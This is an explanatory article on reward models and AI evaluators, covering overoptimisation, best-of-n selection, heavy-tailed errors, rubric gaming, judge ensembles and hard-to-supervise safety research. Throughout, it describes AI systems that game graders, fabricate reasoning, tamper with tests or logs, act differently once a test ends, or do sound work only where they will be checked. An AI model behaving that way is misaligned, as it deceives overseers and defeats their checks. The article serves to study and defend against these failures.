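# Learned evaluators and subtly misaligned AI systems that humans cannot check

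## What an evaluator has to do, and when human checking runs out

In machine learning, an evaluator is a trained model or a procedure that scores, accepts or rejects an AI system or its output. The term covers reward models that guide a system's training, AI models that judge other models' answers, and audits in which a team examines a finished system before its release. Developers rely on evaluators because people cannot read everything that a modern system writes. But developers need evaluators most in cases that people cannot judge themselves, where it is hard to tell whether the evaluator is right.

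A large example from mathematics came on 6 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it grouped the results into 372 families. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, traced the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument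 in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT whom Infobae cites, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, and some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

The first limit on checking the manuscripts is time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field. He found seven relevant, and one had a Lean check, as Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the roughly forty-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Referees can take years over a long technical paper, the mathematician Melissa Lee points out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). With enough specialists and enough years, though, mathematicians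 could probably settle nearly all of the 722 manuscripts.

A checker can also complete a check and reach the wrong verdict. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted proofs for First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems compiled by eleven mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such specialised fields is hard to establish without expert review. Based on expert feedback, its chief scientist judged that at least six of the proofs were likely to be correct. Mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. The First Proof team had also tested other models, which produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

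More hours of work will catch a slip of that kind, but they help less when the checker is examining the wrong object. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came with a Lean version that the computer accepted. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared this code with the written paper in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the two do not match. The Lean code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper, so it proves less than the paper claims. The computer's approval of the code, however careful the check, therefore does not show that the written proof is correct. The mismatch probably does little damage in this case, because Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models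 may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Hansen's team also argue that no computation can guarantee, in general, that a formal proof faithfully translates a text. *Unit* (2026), a paper on software for checking proofs, repeats the point.

In other cases, people lack access to the facts they would need to check. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so outsiders cannot check it yet. Publishing the proof would solve that problem, but nobody can find out directly today whether a twenty-year forecast is right, or what an AI system would do in a situation that its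 developers cannot stage. Even with more or better checkers, people would have only indirect evidence on these questions.

### The two uses of an evaluator, and its two kinds of error

Developers use evaluators as training signals, where the scores shape a system while it is learning, and as acceptance tests, where the verdict decides whether they use the finished system. The same evaluator can serve both purposes, but the demands differ. A training signal has to rank millions of outputs sensibly, and a single bad score does little harm if the errors cancel out. An acceptance test may deliver only one verdict on which a great deal depends.

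Subtle misalignment is the fault an acceptance test most easily misses. It is a departure from what the developers intend that does not show in ordinary use or on tasks people can check. The October sign error looks like a plain mistake of a kind mathematicians also make, and nothing about it suggests misalignment. But a system could write sound proofs wherever Lean or a referee will check them and merely persuasive ones elsewhere. Its record on verified manuscripts would be identical to an honest system's, so an evaluator would have to tell the two apart by some other means.

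Passing a misaligned system is a false acceptance, and failing a good one is a false rejection. The same terms apply to single outputs. When Lee asked one of OpenAI's public models, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. The AI judge's verdict was a correct rejection if the result is wrong and a false rejection if it is right. Until experts finish the audit, nobody can tell which it was or use it to measure how good a judge GPT-5.6 Sol is.

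### How a reward model learns to score

The most common learned evaluator is the reward model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the general scheme: a user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a reward model learns from this feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn a high reward. With language models the feedback usually takes the form of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(A) and r(B), and the usual formula turns the difference into a predicted probability that the person prefers A:

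P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. After that, it can score answers no person has seen. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which the system writes a group of answers to each question. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Yang and colleagues stress that the score is still a proxy for what people want, which is why the number an evaluator gives is called its proxy score.

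Leike and colleagues based their proposal on the assumptions that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. But they noted that judging a bare yes or no may be as hard as answering the question. They therefore proposed asking for an explanation as well, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

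A mathematical proof is about as complete an explanation as anyone could ask for, yet events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's account that the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and verification. At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow it. Machine hours and human hours aren't directly comparable, and Leike and colleagues allowed "easier" to mean fewer insights as well as less labour. Checking a proof may well take fewer insights than finding it, but it no longer seems to take less labour. Yang and colleagues say that outside mathematics, too, direct human evaluation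 grows more costly as a system's reasoning gets longer, and that near or beyond expert level, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

### Accuracy on a test set and accuracy in use

Developers commonly report how often an evaluator agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of cases. This average accuracy is easy to measure but can mislead. In practice, the evaluator needs to be robust, meaning accurate on the systems and outputs it will be used on, including those that training or a developer has selected because the evaluator scored them highly.

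Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is a form of prediction, because calling a system fit for its purpose means forecasting how it will behave outside the test. He borrows the term external validity from the behavioural sciences to describe whether a result holds under conditions other than those of the study. External validity matters as much for evaluators as for the systems they judge.

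A little notation makes the gap visible. Let c(x) equal 1 if the evaluator judges case x correctly and 0 if it does not. Let p(x) be the share of case x in the test set and q(x) its share in actual use. Then

accuracy on the test set = Σ p(x) c(x)

accuracy in use = Σ q(x) c(x)

Suppose an evaluator judges every familiar kind of proof correctly and every unfamiliar kind wrongly. If 2% of the test set is unfamiliar, the evaluator scores 98%. If 40% of the proofs it judges in use are unfamiliar, the same evaluator is 60% accurate. Training that rewards a high proxy score also shifts the shares q(x) towards outputs that the evaluator overrates, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over.

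A larger test set helps up to a point. Burden observes that the number of samples needed for a given coverage rises exponentially with the number of dimensions along which tasks can vary. Six dimensions with ten levels each give a million combinations, and general-purpose systems face tasks that vary in far more than six ways. Where people cannot check the work at all, a developer has no trusted labels to add to the test set, so it leaves out the tasks on which the evaluator's accuracy matters most.

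### What a pass is worth

By Bayes' rule, how much a passed test should reassure us depends on three quantities: the probability before the test that the system is misaligned, the rate at which the evaluator wrongly flags good systems, and the detection rate, which is the probability that it flags a misaligned system. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system has a 10% probability of being misaligned before any test and that the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of good systems. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 are misaligned and 900 are good, and 855 of the good ones pass.

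| Detection rate | Misaligned systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

A pass cuts the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2.3% if the evaluator detects 80% of misaligned systems, but only to about 8.6% if it detects 20%, which hardly justifies running the test. If it detects 5%, it flags misaligned systems exactly as often as good ones, so a pass carries no information. In general, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the rate at which good systems are falsely rejected.

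A developer can estimate f by running the evaluator on systems that it has good reason to trust. Estimating d requires systems that are known to be misaligned, and developers can find or build those only at levels of capability that already exist. An 80% detection rate on those systems is evidence about a stronger one only if the stronger system's faults would look much the same to the evaluator. The developer needs the detection rate on systems stronger than any yet tested, and no one can measure that in advance. Someone who thinks 80% and 20% equally likely has to use the average, 50%, and by the same arithmetic a pass then leaves a 5.5% probability of misalignment. Running the evaluator again doesn't help much, because it will miss the same fault if that fault is of a kind it cannot detect.

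An evaluator that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, but it cannot tell good systems from bad, so a cautious developer should not simply reject more. In the mathematical case, the equivalent policy would be to discard every result without a Lean version. That would throw out more than half of the main results, and if Sutherland is right, most of those are correct or repairable. The harm is less visible in training, where a reward model that marks down sound work because its human teachers could not follow it will teach the system to stop producing such work.

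Making an evaluator stricter without rejecting every system can also achieve little. Suppose the weak evaluator with the 20% detection rate has its threshold for raising a flag lowered, so that it catches 60% of misaligned systems but also fails half of the good ones. Of the 1,000 systems, 40 misaligned and 450 good ones pass. The probability that a passing system is misaligned falls only from 8.6% to 8.2%, and the developer loses another 405 good systems.

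Whether to use a system that passes also depends on the stakes. Suppose that each good system used brings a benefit of 1 and each misaligned one causes a harm of 20. If the evaluator detects 80% of misaligned systems, using every system that passes yields 855 − 400, a net gain of 455. If it detects only 20%, the result is 855 − 1,600, a net loss of 745, and the developer would do better to use none of them.

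## What happens when systems are selected for the evaluator's approval

Those calculations treat the evaluator's error rates as fixed, which is reasonable only while nobody uses the evaluator's scores to choose or shape what it judges. Once a developer does, the error rates change, even if the evaluator stays the same.

Suppose an evaluator judges 99% of a system's answers correctly, and the remaining 1% are bad answers that it scores above all the others. A developer who picks one answer at random gets one of these 1% of the time. A developer who draws 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets one of these whenever the 100 include any, which happens 63% of the time. With 500 answers, it happens 99% of the time. The evaluator's accuracy over all the answers drawn is still 99%.

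Researchers call this procedure best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it trains the system to produce high-scoring answers. In both cases, greater optimisation pressure (stronger selection for a high proxy score) gives the evaluator's rare errors more influence over which answers it approves.

Some evaluator errors do no harm under selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an evaluator that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly. Errors do harm when they affect answers that selection can reach and would favour.

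### Random error, unfamiliar cases and error that a system seeks out

The mildest case is random error. Let the proxy score equal the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, an answer that scores s above average has an expected true quality above average of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The developer gets less improvement than the scores indicate, but selecting harder for high scores still produces better answers.

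An evaluator can also misjudge kinds of answers that were absent from its training data. If the longer answer in each pair that people compared was usually better, a reward model may learn to reward length, even well past the point where extra length helps. Selecting for high scores then favors answers that are too long, so quality can fall while the score rises.

An evaluator's errors can do the most damage when a system seeks them out. A system that could work out how the evaluator reaches its verdicts could look for answers that exploit the procedure. Training can have a similar effect without any such understanding, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the score. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) rank the forms this takes, from exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, to fabricating reasoning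 and manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests or logs. They expect systems to move up this scale as they become more capable. Averaging several scores reduces random error, and broader training data leaves fewer unfamiliar cases, but a system that searches for errors will target those that remain.

### The experiment with a synthetic gold standard

Measuring how optimisation changes quality requires knowing the true quality of a great many outputs, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and defined its score as the true, or "gold", score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised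 language models against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured how far each optimised system had moved from its starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the optimised system gives it with probability P(y), then

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

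The KL divergence is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the optimised system concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection the team calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

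reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α governs the early improvement, and β governs how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The team found the two formulas by trial and error. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

An example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, shows how best-of-n selection behaves.

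| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, or about n = 148 answers. A developer who draws 22,000 answers does about 150 times as much work as at the peak and gets the same gold score as from six or seven answers. The developer would not see this decline in the proxy score, which kept rising in the experiments, roughly in proportion to d. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The two values of d are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a system much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

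Larger evaluators were more robust. With the amount of training data fixed, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose as the proxy model grew. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues compared systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger system started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If this held generally, a fixed evaluator would not become easier to exploit merely because the systems it judged had grown. But two sizes are weak evidence, and they warn that their curves may break down once systems are capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately. The design also leaves out errors in human labels, since the gold model is right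 by definition.

Later work extended the curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit of optimisation depends on the evaluator's training data, which Gao's team had not managed to describe cleanly. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed qualities, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

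σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and only adds risk. Take M = 100,000 and p = 1%. The logarithm is then 7.6 nats and the ceiling 3.9σ. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling to about 4.4σ, an improvement of 14%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the square-root-of-logarithm form fitted the results closely. Buying safety through more comparisons therefore gets expensive quickly, even where people can make the comparisons.

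### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

A curve of average gold scores doesn't show what an optimised system has learned to do. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained evaluators built on two families of open models, Qwen and Llama, and chose two that each agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out cases. They then used each to train systems by reinforcement learning. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by any gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to a KL divergence penalty.

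The researchers then asked the systems about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, as well as ordinary factual questions. Before reinforcement learning, the two starting systems invented details about the nonexistent items in 83% and 95% of cases. Training with the Qwen evaluator raised these rates to 97% and 100%, while training with the Llama evaluator lowered them to 17% and 30%. However, the systems trained with the Llama evaluator also left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. The two evaluators had the same measured accuracy but taught nearly opposite faults, neither of which could be predicted from that accuracy.

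One fault, adopting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, stayed about as common as before training. Neither evaluator penalized it or gave extra credit for it. The team conclude that training amplifies the errors an evaluator rewards and leaves in place those it overlooks. By the same reasoning, training should neither spread nor remove subtle misalignment that doesn't affect the score.

A developer can produce the same effect without changing the system's weights. Wahi reports a case in which an edit to a system's instructions raised a judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

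A system can develop a worse fault even as its gold score rises. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with learned visual rewards, reports runs in which task success went up while one type of failure became more frequent. The simulator recorded both independently of the reward. A check based only on a drop in average performance would have missed the failure, and subtle misalignment is likely to follow the same pattern.

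### When staying close to the starting model protects

The penalty that keeps a system close to its starting model is usually a multiple of the KL divergence between the two, subtracted from the reward. Developers hope that the evaluator stays accurate on behaviour close to its training data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and it did not give a better gold score at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

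Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the protection from a KL limit depends on how often the evaluator makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the starting system's proxy scores have a heavy upper tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some system within the limit reaches the target. If true quality is light-tailed, so that the errors alone make the tail heavy, such a system may be no better than the starting system.

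A system can raise its score substantially while behaving like its starting model nearly all the time. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³. A system that behaves exactly like its starting model 99% of the time, and otherwise gives answers with errors above 1,000, raises its average score by more than 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million on one occasion in 100,000, it also gains more than 10 points, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. This second system would also be hard to catch, since a tester who samples a few thousand of its answers will probably see nothing unusual.

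When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises as the developer relaxes the penalty, and it rises without limit if quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text with exceptionally high scores. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Stronger search methods might find better strings.

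If current evaluators have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao's team saw needs another explanation, and the authors suggest that the errors depend on quality. An invented example shows how this dependence can produce the rise and fall. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores above-average answers perfectly, but its errors on below-average answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The average true quality is about 0.7 among answers that score above 1, about 0.4 among those that score above 2, and −0.2 among those that score above 3, which is worse than no selection. The highest scores come mostly from poor answers that the evaluator happened to overrate, even though it is right on average at every level of quality.

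A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed disaster by capping the score, but this does harm where the true stakes are heavy-tailed too. For example, a capped reward would teach a trading system to ignore huge losses. A small KL divergence also guarantees little in practice. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a legal-reasoning model, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the proxy score rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If the logged figure is an average per token, as it often is in training software, the divergence over whole answers was larger. The sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

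### Changing the criteria during training

Developers now train systems on many tasks that have no single right answer, so a fixed check cannot grade the results. They often use a rubric instead, a list of criteria for each question. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

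Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions the decline was steeper, about 22 points from the peak by step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount would produce a gap, but it would not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose. The gold judge is also a model, and the authors acknowledge that its errors could change as the system changes.

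One remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of the grading criteria at every training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many respects still scores well.

| Gold score, 8-billion-parameter model | No dropout | About half the criteria dropped |
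|---|---|---|
| Medical, peak | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peaks and mainly slowed the decline afterwards. On science questions, the system with dropout lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none. The team ran each condition once, so the 2-point medical difference could be chance, but the 7-point science difference is less likely to be.

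Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together improved results further.

The peaks were so close that a developer could have done about as well by stopping the ordinary run at step 240. But finding that step requires a gold score, which may not exist where people cannot check the work. Dropout is more useful in those cases because it needs no gold score during training, although the team still needed one to show that dropout worked and to choose how many criteria to drop.

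### When several evaluators help

Another natural defence is to average several evaluators, so that an answer has to fool most of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out when this helps. If each of J evaluators makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

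Averaging five evaluators with uncorrelated errors leaves 20% of the variance of a single evaluator's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, and at 0.9, 92% remains. Adding more evaluators can never bring this share below the correlation ρ.

Real AI judges seem to share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and estimated that together they provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item.

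Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors they do not share, so developers cannot rely on it to show when to distrust them. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any set of scores and supposing that some answers are worse than assumed and that every evaluator overrates them by the same amount. The scores remain identical, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell good answers from answers that all the evaluators overrate. To separate them, a developer needs an outside source of truth or a further assumption.

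Averaging evaluators' scores leaves some error, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high because of it. If v is a bound on the spread of the error in the average score (its variance, when errors are normal), the expected overstatement in the best-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset. For one evaluator with v = 1 and 100 answers, this limit is 3.0. Averaging five such evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.4. If the developer then searches through 10,000 answers, the limit for the five evaluators rises to 3.3, which is higher than for one evaluator with 100 answers.

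Averaging several judges has shown only a modest benefit. In a test on school mathematics problems with up to 32 candidate answers each, choosing by the average of five judges instead of by one raised the share of correct answers selected by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the figures may not carry over to stronger systems. Using several evaluators is worthwhile when they fail for different reasons, as with a model and an exact checker, but adds little when they are all versions of much the same model.

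### The argument against building systems that maximise a grade

The alignment researcher Alex Turner draws a more radical conclusion about designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's overriding aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Such an actor has as much reason to find a plan that fools the grader as to find a good one. The more plans it can consider, the more strongly it selects for plans that the grader overrates, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Turner thinks that for any grader people could build, a rich enough space of plans will contain one that defeats it. He thinks this would hold even if a group of wise humans spent thousands of years assessing each plan, because the contents of some plan would impair their judgement.

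Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about what she would evaluate as working hard. Both behave well while they are young, but as the second child grows cleverer, he finds more ways to earn her approval without doing the work. Turner says the same difficulty arises whether the goal is making diamonds, petting dogs or something as complicated as human values. He infers that the design is at fault, not the choice of goal, and that developers should not build systems that aim at a grader's output at all.

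One reply is that the grader can improve along with the actor, since checking a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and shapes its proposals to mislead the grader. Recent experience with mathematical proofs somewhat supports his doubt, although nobody in that case was trying to mislead anyone.

A more promising reply is to search less hard. A system could pick at random from the top 1% of the plans that a trusted model would produce. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted model. If one in a million of the trusted model's plans is a disaster that the grader would approve, the system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 100. Turner objects that somebody must still choose the trusted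 model and the cut-off, and that the model's ordinary plans may not include enough good ones. This is a real limitation, because the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the developer wants to go beyond what the trusted model already does.

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues also show that imperfect graders need not fail under optimization pressure. If their errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, harder search keeps producing better results. Turner's claim is therefore a prediction about the graders people will manage to build. The evidence so far favours him on this point, since the errors of trained evaluators seem to depend on quality, and training finds the errors that raise the score. But the same experiments show results improving before they decline, and Turner accepts that the curse varies in severity and does little harm to someone choosing among three research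 plans.

His argument also covers less than the common use of reward models, because he exempts training that uses a grader to instil some other aim. A system trained on a reward model's scores may never come to aim for high scores. For example, the systems that invented details about nonexistent towns might only have acquired a habit of sounding specific. The argument is persuasive against making an evaluator's verdict the sole aim of a very capable system, but it gives much less reason to stop using evaluators in training.

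Turner advises developers to build systems that value the right things, but a developer who tries this still needs almost the same acceptance test. In Turner's parable, the two children behave alike at first, so the developer needs an evaluator to find out which kind of system the training has produced. However, a system that does not aim to pass the test will not search for the test's weaknesses.

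The selection pressure may instead come from the developer, who might reuse the training judge as the acceptance test or repeat the test until the system passes. In the medical rubric runs, the average training reward late in the run was 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with half the criteria removed, so a developer who relied on it would have preferred the system trained without dropout, which had the lower gold score. In the earlier example with an 80% detection rate, a system that passes when allowed one attempt has a 2.3% probability of being misaligned. If the developer allows up to five attempts and the verdict varies independently between them, a misaligned system passes 67% of the time, and the probability that a passing system is misaligned rises to 7%.

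## When the judges themselves are wrong

The experiments on overoptimisation treated a gold score as the truth. In practice, the most trusted standard is often human judgement, and people make mistakes. How much those mistakes harm an evaluator trained on their judgements depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

Suppose reviewers label proofs as sound or flawed, and 80% of their labels are right. The mistakes could be random, so that every proof has a 20% chance of getting the wrong label. Or 20% of the proofs could contain a subtle kind of error that every reviewer overlooks, while the reviewers label the rest correctly.

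| Reviewers per proof | Majority is right, random slips | Majority is right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 80% |

An evaluator trained on many proofs gets much the same benefit as a majority vote, because it pools the labels of similar proofs. If the reviewers' mistakes are random, most labels for each kind of proof are right, and the evaluator can learn to give the right verdict nearly every time. But if the reviewers share a blind spot, they label every subtly flawed proof "sound", and the evaluator learns to do the same.

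When the two evaluators are tested against new human labels, the worse one scores higher. The evaluator trained on labels with random errors matches only about 80% of the new labels, although its verdicts are correct. The evaluator with the blind spot matches all of them but is wrong about one proof in five. Agreement between reviewers is also misleading, because two reviewers who make random errors agree on 68% of the proofs, while two who share the blind spot agree on all of them.

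### Hard-to-supervise tasks

On some tasks, systematic error may affect much of the work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture doesn't meet this definition, because people do it reliably even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus. A long proof may take years to check, but mathematicians agree on what would make it correct, so the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released largely fall outside the definition too.

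Much of the research on AI safety is itself hard to check, because researchers cannot put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results carry over.

Bowkis and colleagues apply the idea to having AI agents do more and more of the safety research, a leading proposal for keeping very capable AI systems safe. They argue that even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage this research, their errors would be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to find them.

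Developers train AI research agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 100 studies contain 10 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 1 obvious error and 9 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now catch 18% of the errors instead of 50%. A developer who counts caught errors sees them fall from 10 to about 2 and may conclude that the research has become five times as reliable. But the errors that get past review have fallen only from 10 to about 8.

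Selecting for approval is therefore enough to concentrate the errors and create false confidence, but in this example the research still improves slightly. For the research to get worse, training would also have to create errors that reviewers miss, for example by making wrong conclusions more persuasive.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes unlike human ones. They imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. This premise seems weaker, because reviewers can learn to look for a mistake once somebody has found it, and some inhuman mistakes are easy to see, like the placeholder lists that one model produced after long training on rubrics.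 The premise matters if agents keep making new kinds of mistakes faster than reviewers learn to spot them, which Bowkis and colleagues don't measure.

A further premise is that safety research on very capable systems may come to depend on arguments that use unfamiliar concepts or draw on patterns across vast amounts of data, and that people therefore cannot follow. Reviewers could not find the errors in such an argument however long they looked. A developer could refuse to rely on any such argument, but it would then reject the sound ones too and might lose the only research that works.

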